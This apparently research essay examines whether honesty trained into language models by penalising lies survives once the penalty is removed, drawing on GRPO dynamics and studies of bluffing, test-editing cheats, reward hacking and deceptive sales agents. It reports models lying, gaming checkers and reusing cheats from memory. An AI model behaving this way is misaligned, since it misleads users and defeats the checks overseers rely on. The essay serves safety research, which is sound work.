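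If lying declines like 1/t during penalized training, longer training delays relapse for longer. Suppose a lie earns m less than an honest answer under the penalty and g more once the penalty is gone. In the simple two-response model, t steps of penalized training then delay relapse by about (m/g) · t steps. With stakes of 1, a detection rate of 80 percent and a penalty of 2, m is 0.6 and g is 1, so 1,000 penalized steps delay relapse by about 600 steps. This resembles Brennan and colleagues' counting rule, in which contrary experience has to build up before behavior reverses, but the agent here keeps no record of its experience and relapses slowly only because it seldom tries lying.

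A KL anchor might be expected to prevent such a collapse by pulling the model back toward its reference. Che and colleagues show that this pull is

β · p(1 − p) · (v − v₀)

where p is the probability of answering, v is the log-odds of answering, and v₀ is the same quantity for the reference model. The gap v − v₀ grows only slowly as p falls, while p(1 − p) shrinks almost in proportion to p. The anchor's pull therefore vanishes along with the push from the reward. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses, fades in the same way. The KL formula gives the mix of responses at which training would eventually settle, but the model may take extremely long to get there.

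The total KL penalty for never answering is also small. If the reference model answers 88 percent of the time, the KL divergence of a model that never answers is about 2.1, which lowers the reward by 0.02 points at β = 0.01. If a model was penalized for lying and has almost stopped, even a KL penalty toward a reference model that often lies would therefore restore lying very slowly. The reverse divergence, KL(reference ‖ policy), would grow without limit as the policy stopped answering, but developers don't normally use it.

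Che and colleagues also trained real models on trivia questions. They restricted the first word fragment to one of two options, meaning answer or refuse, so they could read the probability of answering directly. In all three runs, on 500 held-out questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B could mostly answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a comparison run that ignored the rewards on hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. After the collapse, the measured push from the reward was zero, and the push from the anchor was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

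In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model recovered without any change to the training. It had also collapsed by step 10, and its probability of answering then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900 it started answering again, and the median probability returned to 1.0. If the suppressed behavior had been lying, the model would have seemed honest for several thousand steps and then started lying again.

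### The size of the stakes can stop mattering

Raising the stakes g may not shorten the time to relapse under GRPO, although the formula implies that it should. Suppose seven honest replies in a group of eight earn the same reward and the eighth, a lie, earns more. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the lie's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, whether it earned 0.3 more or 30 more. Che and colleagues prove more generally that when a behavior occurs less than about once per group, only the sign of its gain affects the advantage, not the size. Dropping the division, as Bottman and Oblomkov did, restores the effect of size. Differences among the honest replies, such as whether they led to a sale, also restore it to some extent.

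For the same reason, the size of the penalty stops mattering when lies are rare. Suppose a judge catches 40 percent of lies, the penalty is 20 and the stakes are 1. A lie then loses 7 points on average, but 60 percent of lies still score higher than the honest replies in their group, so this form of GRPO makes rare lies more likely. In Che and colleagues' analysis, behavior like this settles at a rate on the order of one per group, because the average loss matters again once the behavior is more common. A larger penalty would not remove the remaining lies, but a judge that caught more than half of them would.

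Che and colleagues propose fixing the problem with abstention by removing the option to abstain during training. The model must answer every question and also report its confidence c, for which it earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer earns an additional reward. Developers decide only at deployment how much confidence an answer needs. Because the model reports its confidence every time, it always gets feedback on that report. In the small model, the share of questions that passed the threshold rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. However, the confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, so these runs did not test confidence stated in words. They also did not test lying. A similar design for honesty might require the model to record its belief separately after every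 reply and reward the accuracy of that record.

### Entropy collapse and runs that stop learning

Exploration collapse is the loss of one alternative, such as lying, whereas entropy collapse is a broader loss of variety in which the policy concentrates on a few responses to each prompt. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces entropy collapse to a feedback loop in GRPO. The model samples likely word fragments most often, so successful responses consist mostly of fragments that were already likely. Rewarding these responses makes those fragments even more likely, so unlikely ones appear even less often in the next batch.

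A model can suffer exploration collapse without entropy collapse. The laptop agent might describe the battery honestly in many different ways, and keep learning which of them sell, without ever lying about it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging the share of groups in which every response earned the same reward. This is a good check for stalled training, but it would miss the laptop agent's problem because its honest replies still earn different rewards. To catch that problem, an evaluator has to count the groups that contain both a lie and an honest reply.

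In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to carry out household tasks in a text game, with an extra training objective of predicting what it would observe next. In one run, the success rate fell to zero within 20 steps and stayed there for the remaining 130. Every attempt in every group failed, so the model had no successes to learn from. A second run, which differed only in its random seed, also fell to zero but recovered after about ten steps and ended with a success rate near 72 percent. A third did well until about step 85, then fell to zero and stayed there. Because results can vary this much between seeds, a single run in which honesty lasts is weak evidence.

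Penalties can also damage a model so that its bad behavior disappears along with much of its ability to do the task. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalized models when a monitor flagged their responses as reward hacking. Twelve of their 670 runs degenerated: the model was right less than half as often as before training, and it wasn't hacking either. All twelve were on coding tasks. Ten involved a monitor, and the other two came from a reward that gave partial credit.

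In a typical case, the monitor penalized most responses in a group, often wrongly, while a few useless ones went unpenalized. These scored better than other wrong answers, so training reinforced them until the model produced little else. Some models returned trivial programs that didn't attempt the problem, and others returned blank space or garbled text. Once all responses received about the same reward, the advantages vanished and entropy collapsed. Degeneration was more frequent at high penalty weights. When the weight was twice the reward for a correct solution, a penalty that scaled with the monitor's suspicion score averaged almost as much as that reward, so most of the training signal came from the monitor.

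A model that outputs only blank space tells no lies, so a lying rate of zero is weak evidence of honesty unless the model still does its task. Such degenerate runs were under 2 percent of the total, so they are unlikely to explain lasting honesty in general, but measuring task performance is an easy way to rule them out.

### What brings the lies back

If lying has only become too rare to sample, anything that makes the model sample lies again can start a relapse.

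Raising the sampling temperature flattens the policy's probabilities. For a single choice between lying and honesty, raising it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which turns one lie in 100,000 replies into about one in 300. More than half of all steps with 256 samples would then contain a lie. In other settings, raising the temperature has a poor record of fixing collapse. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) found that temperature changes how fast a model collapses but not whether it does. However, the models in that study earned reward for agreeing with their own most common answer, so the reward itself caused the collapse. When lies earn more than honesty, the reward favors the rare response, so a higher temperature only has to make that response appear.

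An entropy bonus is less reliable because it weakens as lies become rare. *EEPO* (2025) reports that entropy fell sharply within a few training steps on mathematics problems, even with a bonus ten times the size earlier work suggested. Hwang and Hwang analyze a more direct bonus, which adds reward for uncommon answers. In their setting, it prevents collapse only if it exceeds 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G samples, or about 0.5 for groups of eight. This threshold is two to three times higher if the bonus is added after GRPO's normalization. They also found that preventing a collapse takes less exploration than undoing one. An entropy bonus in the later run may therefore fail to bring lying back, and that failure would not show that the model has a stable disposition to be honest.

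Seeding avoids these difficulties. An experimenter adds some successful lies to the training data, or briefly trains the model to imitate them, until the model lies in perhaps 1 percent of its replies. For a model that started at one lie in 100,000 replies, the formula then predicts relapse about 1,000 times sooner.

New prompts can have a similar effect without any change to the weights, because the chance of lying differs from prompt to prompt. For example, *P^2O* (2026) froze a model partway through training and collected hard mathematics problems on which every attempt in a group had failed. When it put these problems into new prompt templates, 202 of the groups produced at least one success, and the average variance of rewards rose from 0 to 0.12. Similarly, an agent that never lies about batteries could lie at a noticeable rate about delivery dates.

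The last route, which the 1/ε formula leaves out, is lying that the model learns on one task and carries over to another. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small Qwen3 models could cheat on programming problems. The initial rate of cheating did not by itself determine when cheating took over, since some models that rarely cheated at first came to cheat sooner than others that cheated more often. The order of the problems and the learning rate also mattered, and sampling more responses per problem could make cheating take over sooner. In the simulator the researchers fitted to these runs, reinforcing a cheat on one problem raises its probability on others. On one set of problems, programs with the expected outputs written in eventually dominated, although ordinary wrong programs that passed the visible tests were much more common at first.

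How far such behavior spreads depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers had more trouble than expected getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating from one coding problem to another. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments (training on example responses), OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. The 1/ε formula is therefore a baseline for prompts that do not influence each other, and relapse can come much sooner when cheating carries over.

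### Separating collapse from disposition

These ways of reviving lies suggest a test in which the experimenter starts from the penalized model, removes the penalty, turns off the KL anchor and trains with several random seeds on a task where lying is supposed to earn more reward than honesty.

Before this later run, the experimenter estimates the chance of lying on each kind of prompt. If 10,000 replies contain no lie, the rate is probably below 0.03 percent, but it could be 0.02 percent or one in a billion, which would predict very different times to relapse. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to study rarer behavior. Researchers train a copy of the model to cheat, use the copy's reasoning to prompt the original, and then correct for how unlikely that reasoning was. Early in training, this method underestimates the true rate by orders of magnitude, so the experimenter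 can't use it to set an exact deadline for relapse.

During the run, the experimenter counts the lies and compares their rewards with those of honest replies in the same groups. This can rule out exploration collapse without further intervention. For example, after Bottman and Oblomkov cut the reward for honest attempts, their model sampled bluffs again, but the bluffs received lower rewards than honest replies, so the model's honesty did not depend on a lack of sampled bluffs.

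If the model rarely samples lies, the experimenter repeats the run with seeded lies, graded like any other reply. A comparison run with the same number of seeded honest replies shows whether the added text affected the model in some other way.

A relapse after seeding would show that honesty had lasted because lies were missing, but it would not rule out a stable disposition. To test whether anything besides rarity holds lying back, the experimenter could compare it with a harmless habit, such as ending a reply with a joke. The experimenter would penalize jokes until they were as rare as lies, then remove the penalty and give the same extra reward for either. If both returned at the same speed, rarity would explain the whole delay in lying's return.

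| Test | Exploration collapse | Honesty that still pays | Stable disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count lies and compare rewards | Hardly any lies, but those that occur earn more | Lies earn no more than honest replies | Few lies, even though they earn more |
| Seed some lies | Relapse, much sooner than without seeding | The seeded lies die out | Slow relapse or none |
| Pay equally for lies and an equally rare habit | Both return at about the same speed | Does not apply, since lying now pays | The habit returns sooner |
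| Try unfamiliar prompts without more training | Honesty may fail wherever lying is still common | Honesty where the model expects it to pay | Honesty |

The last row distinguishes lost exploration from an honest disposition most clearly, because rewarding lies for long enough could wear down any disposition. None of the experiments described here has run the whole procedure on lying.

### Whether honesty that never gets unlearned is good enough

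A developer might reply that the reason for the agent's honesty doesn't matter. If the agent lies too rarely during training to learn that lying is rewarded, customers still get the truth.

For some limited purposes, a developer doesn't need to know whether an agent's honesty comes from a stable disposition. Suppose the developer knows that the agent lies about once in 10 million replies, plans a later training run that samples 100,000, and will deploy the agent on the same kinds of questions. The chance that the run contains even one lie is about 1 percent, and a single lie would hardly change the model, so the honesty should last through the run.

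The argument fails if the lying rate is low only on average. An overall rate of one in 100,000 could consist of a 1 percent rate on one prompt in a thousand and almost none elsewhere. On those few prompts, lying would return about a thousand times sooner than at the average rate, and it could then spread to the rest. Lying could also return in a much longer run. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, stopped answering for thousands of steps and then resumed.

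Agents with memory can also rediscover a profitable lie after training has ended. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with notes from earlier games and a hidden way to find out the answer. Models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again, even though their weights never changed. A sales agent that records which replies close deals could learn in the same way from a single lie that worked. Many training steps without a lie would do little to prevent this.

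## Training runs in which the payoff changes midway

The most direct way to test whether honesty lasts is to train a model while honesty earns more reward than lying, change the payoff, and keep training. Bottman and Oblomkov did this with small models on a logic task. They set the payoffs so that bluffing would have earned the starting model more than honest work, and they never penalized lies. Honesty lasted in the runs they designed around this change, but mostly because the models had become better at the honest work in the meantime, so it still earned more than bluffing.

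### Bluffs and honest attempts

Most of the runs replace the code-checking task with problems in Datalog, a small logic language. Each problem lists some facts, some rules (for example, that p3 holds if p1 and p2 hold) and a goal, and the model has to decide whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. If it answers "derivable", it should give a proof. If it answers "underivable", it should list everything that follows, with a reason for each item. A program checks that this list is complete and leaves out the goal.

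When the goal doesn't follow, a bluff is the false answer "derivable", which earns a fixed reward b even though it has no valid proof. An honest attempt is the answer "underivable" together with the list, which earns r if the checker accepts the list and nothing otherwise. A program could check both kinds of answer here, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward bluffs to imitate the code-checking task, where no test can confirm that a program is correct. In every Datalog run that rewarded bluffs, b was 0.6.

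The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on worked examples to make two starting models, one trained on problems with proofs two levels deep (depth 2) and the other on problems with proofs three levels deep (depth 3). The success rate p, the share of honest attempts that the checker accepts, was 0.77 at depth 2 and 0.66 at depth 3. Honesty is the share of underivable problems that a model calls underivable, whether or not its list is right. It started at about 99 percent at depth 2 and 94 percent at depth 3. A run survives if honesty is at least 60 percent at the end and collapses if it is at most 20 percent.

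### The threshold from one GRPO group

Suppose a GRPO group contains n answers to the same underivable problem, of which k are bluffs and n − k are honest attempts. A bluff earns b and an attempt earns pr on average, so the group's expected mean reward is (k·b + (n − k)·pr)/n. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

advantage of an attempt = k/n · (pr − b)

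In any group that contains both kinds of answer, the signs depend only on whether b or pr is larger. Training should therefore preserve honesty when

pr/b > 1

With p = 0.77, b = 0.6 and r = 0.737, an attempt earns 0.57 on average and the ratio is 0.95. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of about +0.023 and each attempt about −0.008. These differences are small, but they favor bluffing in every mixed group. Raising r to 0.831 brings the ratio to 1.07 and reverses the signs.

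This is the lying condition again, with no penalty and stakes of b − pr. Unlike the laptop agent's stakes, these shrink as the model gets better at honest attempts, even if the developers don't change the rewards.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions. Some started from a "sharpened" model, which had already been trained with a reward of 1 for any answer with a valid proof or list and 0 for a bluff. The table gives the ratios closest to the threshold at which every run collapsed and at which every run survived.

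| Task and starting model | Success rate p | All runs collapsed at pr/b = | All runs survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | no such ratio found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
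| School mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker, because most entries come from one seed and the gaps for code are wide.

The mathematics condition uses the same scoring as Che and colleagues' abstention experiments. Adding λ to every payoff leaves the advantages unchanged and gives the form used here, with b = λ for "I don't know" and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. For this model, the ratio falls below 1 when the penalty exceeds 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model ended both runs answering "I don't know" on at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training.

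### The early dip

Just above the threshold, honesty first falls and then recovers. This happens because the model still gets some problems wrong early in training when the goal does follow, and GRPO pushes it toward the right answer, "derivable". The same weights produce the answers to all problems, so this push also makes the model bluff on underivable ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step raises honesty only when

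p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted toward problems on which the model still gives both answers, and κ is the push from the derivable problems relative to the push from the underivable ones. κ depends on how strongly an update on one kind of problem affects the other, which the researchers measured by comparing gradients. At depth 2, the derivable problems moved the model's answers on underivable problems about as much as the underivable problems did. But κ shrinks quickly, because after 13 to 18 steps the model almost always answers the derivable problems correctly.

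At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty in the depth-2 runs fell from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent at the first evaluations, then rose back to at least 94 percent. The drop was much deeper on code. At 1.25, the Qwen model's rate of calling buggy programs buggy fell from 66 percent to 0 by step 40 and recovered to only 39 percent by step 100.

When the researchers removed the correct programs from the training data, the dip disappeared, and the model called 92 percent of buggy programs buggy after ten steps. By step 30, however, it also called every correct program buggy. Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily has a similar but milder effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs at the end of training, down from 80 and 74 percent. Testing the models only on buggy programs would not reveal these errors on correct ones.

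### The race and the lottery

Below the threshold, bluffs earn more reward at first, but training with the checker also improves the model's lists. If p rises enough to lift pr above b while honest attempts are still common, honesty recovers. If honest attempts vanish first, no group contains both kinds of answer and the collapse is permanent. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. The permanent collapse is exploration collapse with the roles reversed, since here the model stops sampling honest answers.

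A control called the lottery tests whether improvement decides the outcome. It pays r for an honest attempt with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the list is right. Attempts therefore earn the same on average as they do under the checker at the start of training, but the model gains nothing from improving them.

At depth 2 and a ratio of 0.95, the researchers ran four seeds with each reward. In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell to lows between 6 and 48 percent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent by step 160. All four lottery runs ended at 0 or 1 percent. Under the checker, the success rate on fresh problems rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, so an honest attempt came to earn 0.64 on average, more than the 0.6 for a bluff. Only about 1 point of a 12-point gain in the validity of the models' attempts came from a change in which problems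 they attempted, so they had not simply stopped attempting the hard ones.

At depth 3 and a ratio of 0.92, three runs with the checker fell to between 4 and 15 percent, then rose to end at 20, 36 and 47 percent, while three lottery runs ended at almost zero. Across all nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker survived, two ended between 20 and 60 percent, and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed. The two lottery runs above the threshold stayed honest, so the lottery isn't harmful in itself.

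Improvement can preserve honesty only close to the threshold, where the outcome of a single run depends partly on luck. At depth 2 and a ratio of 0.80, every run collapsed even with the checker. At 0.93, one seed survived while the other was at 35 percent after 100 steps. The researchers also simulated the race and recorded the simulation's predictions before the depth-3 runs at 0.92 had finished. It gave each seed with the checker a 4 to 13 percent chance of surviving and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the six survived.

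### Generous, then cut

The race suggests a training schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". Developers first give honest attempts a high reward, so that the model keeps making them and improves. They lower the reward once the model is good enough that honest attempts will still get more reward than bluffs.

At depth 2, the researchers trained one model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0 (r = 2.329). They then cut the payoff r to 0.737, where the starting model's ratio is 0.95, and trained for another 100 steps. They kept b at 0.6 throughout. Honesty stayed between 89 and 99 percent at every evaluation after the cut, whereas in all four seeds trained at the lower payoff from the start, it fell to between 6 and 48 percent before recovering.

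At depth 3, the generous phase was 200 steps of sharpening, during which bluffs earned nothing. The researchers then raised b to 0.6 and set r to 0.831, giving a ratio of 0.92 when calculated with the starting model's success rate. Three seeds continued from the same sharpened model. They ended at 78 to 82 percent honesty after 160 steps and never fell below 67 percent. The three seeds that trained at these payoffs from the start ended at 20 to 47 percent.

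Honesty still earned more reward than lying in all four of these runs, so the model was not resisting a profitable lie. At depth 2, the generous phase had raised the success rate to 0.866, so an attempt earned 0.64 on average after the cut, compared with 0.6 for the bluff. The untrained model would have earned only 0.57 per attempt. At depth 3, sharpening had raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77 and an attempt's average reward from 0.55 to 0.64. Based on the trained models' success rates, the new ratios of an attempt's average reward to the bluff's were about 1.06 at depth 2 and 1.07 at depth 3.

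The depth-2 model tried bluffing again. None of its answers to underivable training problems were bluffs in the first ten steps after the cut, but about 8 percent were in steps 21 to 60, and under 2 percent were by the end. Between steps 21 and 100, 99 groups contained both a bluff and an attempt, and the attempts earned more in the great majority of them. So exploration collapse doesn't explain why honesty lasted.

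### The run cut below its own threshold

In another run at depth 2, the researchers used the lottery during the generous phase. The model stayed at least 98 percent honest for those 100 steps, but its success rate did not improve and ended at 0.76. They then made the same cut and switched to the checker. An attempt now earned only 0.56 on average, so this model's own ratio was 0.93 and it stood to gain by bluffing.

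This time the model started bluffing again. Honesty fell to 83 percent at step 40, 67 percent at step 60 and 29 percent at step 80, then returned to 83 percent by step 100. By then the checker had raised the success rate to 0.85, so honest attempts earned 0.63 on average, which was again more than a bluff earned.

Bottman and Oblomkov note that their rule for when to cut may be too cautious, since this model ended honest despite starting below the threshold. But the run is weak evidence for a stable disposition, because the model bluffed more and more while bluffing earned more reward, and honesty returned only after honest attempts had become the better choice. Luck may also have played a part, since at the same ratio only one of two seeds that started without a generous phase ended honest. The run's generous phase was as long as the one with the checker and just as well rewarded at the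 start, so extra training at high reward wasn't enough to prevent the dip. The model also had to become better at honest attempts.

### Relapses when honesty no longer paid

The clearest relapses occurred in runs that the researchers used only to locate the threshold. These runs started from sharpened models, which had trained for 100 or 200 steps on a reward that gave nothing for bluffs. Once the new reward gave 0.6 for a bluff, some of these models were below their own threshold. The table lists every Datalog run in which the payoffs changed between phases, by the model's own ratio at that point.

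| First phase | Own ratio after the change | Lowest honesty afterwards | Final honesty | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, sharpened | 1.60 | 97% | 99% | 1 |
| Depth 2, sharpened | 1.10 | 94% | 95% | 1 |
| Depth 2, generous pay with the checker | 1.06 | 89% | 99% | 1 |
| Depth 2, generous pay with the lottery | 0.93 | 29% | 83% | 1 |
| Depth 2, sharpened | 0.90 | 49% | 49%, still falling | 1 |
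| Depth 2, sharpened | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Depth 3, sharpened | 1.07 | 67% | 78–82% | 3 |
| Depth 3, sharpened | 0.93 | 18% | 38% | 1 |

Honesty survived in all six runs with a ratio above 1. All four runs with a ratio below 1 relapsed at least partly, and only one had clearly recovered by step 100. At a ratio of 0.60, the sharpened depth-2 model went from 97 percent honest at step 20 to 34 percent at step 40 and zero at step 60. Its earlier training delayed the relapse, since the unsharpened model at the same ratio had already reached zero by step 40. One would expect a delay of roughly 20 steps if bluffs were merely rarer at the start and the early dip had already passed.

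The pattern fits honesty that lasts only as long as it is rewarded. It doesn't support a stable disposition to be honest, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding one. The training data taught a 3-billion-parameter model a narrow skill, not a general lesson about telling the truth, and the KL anchor was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. The false answers do seem to be bluffs, since a probe of the collapsed depth-2 models' internal activity could still tell the two kinds of problem apart. But four relapses with one seed each, in one model family and on one artificial task, can't show how a large chatbot with extensive honesty training would behave.

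### Translating a penalty into a lower payoff

Although Bottman and Oblomkov did not penalize bluffs, a penalty fits into their formula. With q and λ as in the lying condition, a bluff earns b − qλ on average, and honesty pays when

pr > b − qλ

They did not test a penalty, but their result can be restated in terms of one. In the depth-2 model, with r fixed at 0.737 and b at 0.6, an expected penalty of 0.41 would lower the bluff's average reward to 0.19 and raise the ratio to 3.0, as in the generous phase. Removing the penalty would return the ratio to 0.95, the same as after the cut. The depth-3 schedule is even closer to removing a penalty, because the reward for a bluff actually rose from 0 to 0.6 between the phases.

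In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles in code and can cheat by editing the puzzle or the test. A real solution earns 1, a failure 0, and a cheat 1 minus the penalty. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average than cheating only if more than 75 percent of them succeed when the penalty is 0.25, or more than 25 percent when it is 0.75. In training, penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it more. The penalty stayed in place throughout these runs, so they don't test whether honesty lasts after it is removed.

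The translation is least reliable where honesty takes no skill. A Datalog model can get better at writing lists, which is how it won the race. The laptop agent already knows that the battery lasts an hour, and practice won't make that fact more attractive to buyers. It could learn to sell honestly by, perhaps, stressing the low price, but it would have to raise its honest sales from 40 to 70 percent before honesty paid as well as lying. Many profitable lies leave even less room for the honest alternative to improve, and in those cases penalized training would not keep honesty profitable after the penalty ended.

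A penalty also requires more information than the checker has. The Datalog checker can detect only that an answer says "derivable" without a valid proof, which could be either a bluff or a failed proof of something true. Lowering the payoff b for all such answers would punish honest mistakes too, and penalizing only the bluffs requires a judge that can determine which goals really follow. The two penalties would also affect training differently. Under Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.1 for every "correct" verdict from the Qwen code model, with r at 0.388, would make honesty on buggy programs rise from the first step, but would also teach the model to call correct programs buggy. Lowering b to 0.1 only for bluffs would avoid that error, but honesty would dip first because the correct programs would still reinforce the "correct" verdict at full strength.

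Bottman and Oblomkov also kept b constant, whereas the average reward for a penalized bluff rises if the judge's hit rate falls. The threshold depends on the version of GRPO. They calculate that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation would have lowered the ratio at the depth-2 threshold from about 1 to 0.77, but they did not train any models that way.

### Path dependence in preference training

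In the Datalog runs, an earlier phase of training changed how a model responded to later payoffs in a way that helped honesty. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) found an effect in the opposite direction with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the preferred one, without a separate reward for each sample. Pollanen treats DPO's coefficient β as the amount of alignment pressure. This reading is unusual, because β is the strength of the KL anchor in the standard derivation.

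Pollanen trained Mistral-7B on two schedules that both ended at β = 0.01. One used 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used 0.02 for 200 steps and then 0.01 for another 200. Pollanen ran each schedule with five seeds and compared how much probability the models gave to right answers relative to wrong ones, with positive scores favoring the right answer.

| Test | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
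|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims (sycophancy) | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The sycophancy test is the closest to honesty, but its result is the weakest. The difference is large but not statistically significant, and the test has only two items, one about a flat earth and one about bad arithmetic. Even the logic result loses significance in a second statistical test that makes fewer assumptions (p = 0.0625). The training path through the higher β was also twice as long, so the extra 200 steps might have caused the decline regardless of β. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have separated the two explanations.

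Pollanen's result therefore supports only the conclusion that a model may not return to its old behavior when a training setting returns to its old value. Training with an honesty penalty might leave the model with better honest skills, as sharpening did, or it might do damage that remains after the penalty is gone.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) suggests that earlier rewards can also affect how quickly a model learns later. Small Qwen3 models played button games. Those whose rewards depended on their own answers learned later tasks faster, while training on rewards that didn't depend on the models' answers did little harm to later learning. The first kind of reward resembles the checker, and the second resembles the lottery. If the result carries over to honesty training, a model trained by a judge whose rewards depended on its answers might also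 adapt faster to a later reward for lying, although nobody has tested this.

Suppressing a behavior can also leave the underlying abilities intact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then continued with text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text with the missing rules, but could still interpret those rules for much more of the training. A model that stops lying under a penalty may likewise keep all the abilities it needs to lie, so that only its output would have to change for it to relapse.

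### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have trained a model under a penalty for lying, removed the penalty, and then tracked how often the model lied during further reinforcement learning. Several studies include parts of this experiment.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, come close to this kind of training run. They first taught models to follow planted hints toward wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, then used GRPO to reward the true answer with +1 and the planted one with −1. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, this cut the rate at which hints turned right answers into wrong ones from 70 percent to about 7 percent. They then trained the models further to see whether the habit returned, but this training used example responses for the models to imitate, so the models never had the chance to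 try the old behavior themselves and be rewarded for it. Following a hint is also only partly like lying, since a model might trust a hint presented as coming from a senior researcher.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on clinical counseling and creative writing tasks. During a run, the training program adds penalties for particular behaviors, discards some of them and sometimes brings one back, while a judge records how often each behavior occurs. Some records continue after the program has discarded a penalty, but only because scoring lags behind training. A version that deliberately kept measuring behaviors after their penalties were discarded, and included lying among them, would supply much of the missing evidence.

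The closest result on lying itself comes from *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), in which language models play merchants in a simulated marketplace and lying lowers a merchant's reputation. The merchants fabricated less when they received a short note reminding them to watch their reputation and sales after a drop, but they started again once their reputation had recovered. A memory of earlier drops made honesty stable among the heaviest fabricators. The merchants' honesty seems to depend on its payoff, but the notes and memories changed what they read, so the result can't show how a penalty changes a model's weights or how long that change lasts.

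Running the full experiment on the Datalog task would require little compute, since 100 training steps take about ten hours on one GPU. The researchers would need to penalize bluffs directly, remove the penalty when the model's own ratio would fall well below 1, and use enough seeds to distinguish a relapse from an unlucky run. They could also vary the length of the penalized phase to see whether the 20-step delay in the sharpened depth-2 run grows with more honesty training.

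## Tests of trained models where nothing is penalized

After training, researchers can give new prompts to a model that was penalized for lying and see whether it lies. Its weights no longer change, so on prompts like those in training it should behave as it did at the end of training, and honesty on those prompts is weak evidence of why the model is honest. Honesty on a different task is stronger evidence, because a model that learned only to avoid certain lies in certain settings would not necessarily tell the truth elsewhere. Several studies have trained models to be more honest or to cheat less, but only some tested the models on a different task.

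### Penalized deception in the housing task

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose method rewards task success and penalizes deception, trained a model to play a seller who wants a buyer to come to a house showing. The seller knows whether the house is big, whether it has a garage, a basement or a backyard, and whether the neighborhood is quiet. The buyer, played by another language model, wants some of these features and mostly trusts the seller.

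The researchers measure deception by its effect on the buyer. After the conversation, a language model estimates what the buyer believes about each of the five features. Belief misalignment is then

(false beliefs at the end − false beliefs at the start) / number of seller messages

which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the buyer at first believes that the house has all five features, when it has only three. If three honest messages correct both errors, the score before rescaling is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67.

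This measure also detects when sellers mislead without stating anything false. In one example, a support agent sells a heavy laptop with poor battery life and no touchscreen. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the agent praises the "responsive panel". A judge that looks for deceptive statements finds none, but the customer ends up with false beliefs about three of five features. In a test where 20 people rated 60 dialogues for deception, their ratings correlated with belief misalignment at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures.

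Abdulhai and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate example dialogues, then trained it further with one of three algorithms. PPO and REINFORCE use messages the model generates, while KTO uses examples labeled good or bad.

| Training | What it aimed for | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | General helpfulness | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | Copying the dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
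| Imitation | Copying a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO | Task success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO | Low deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO | Both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE | Low deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO | Low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

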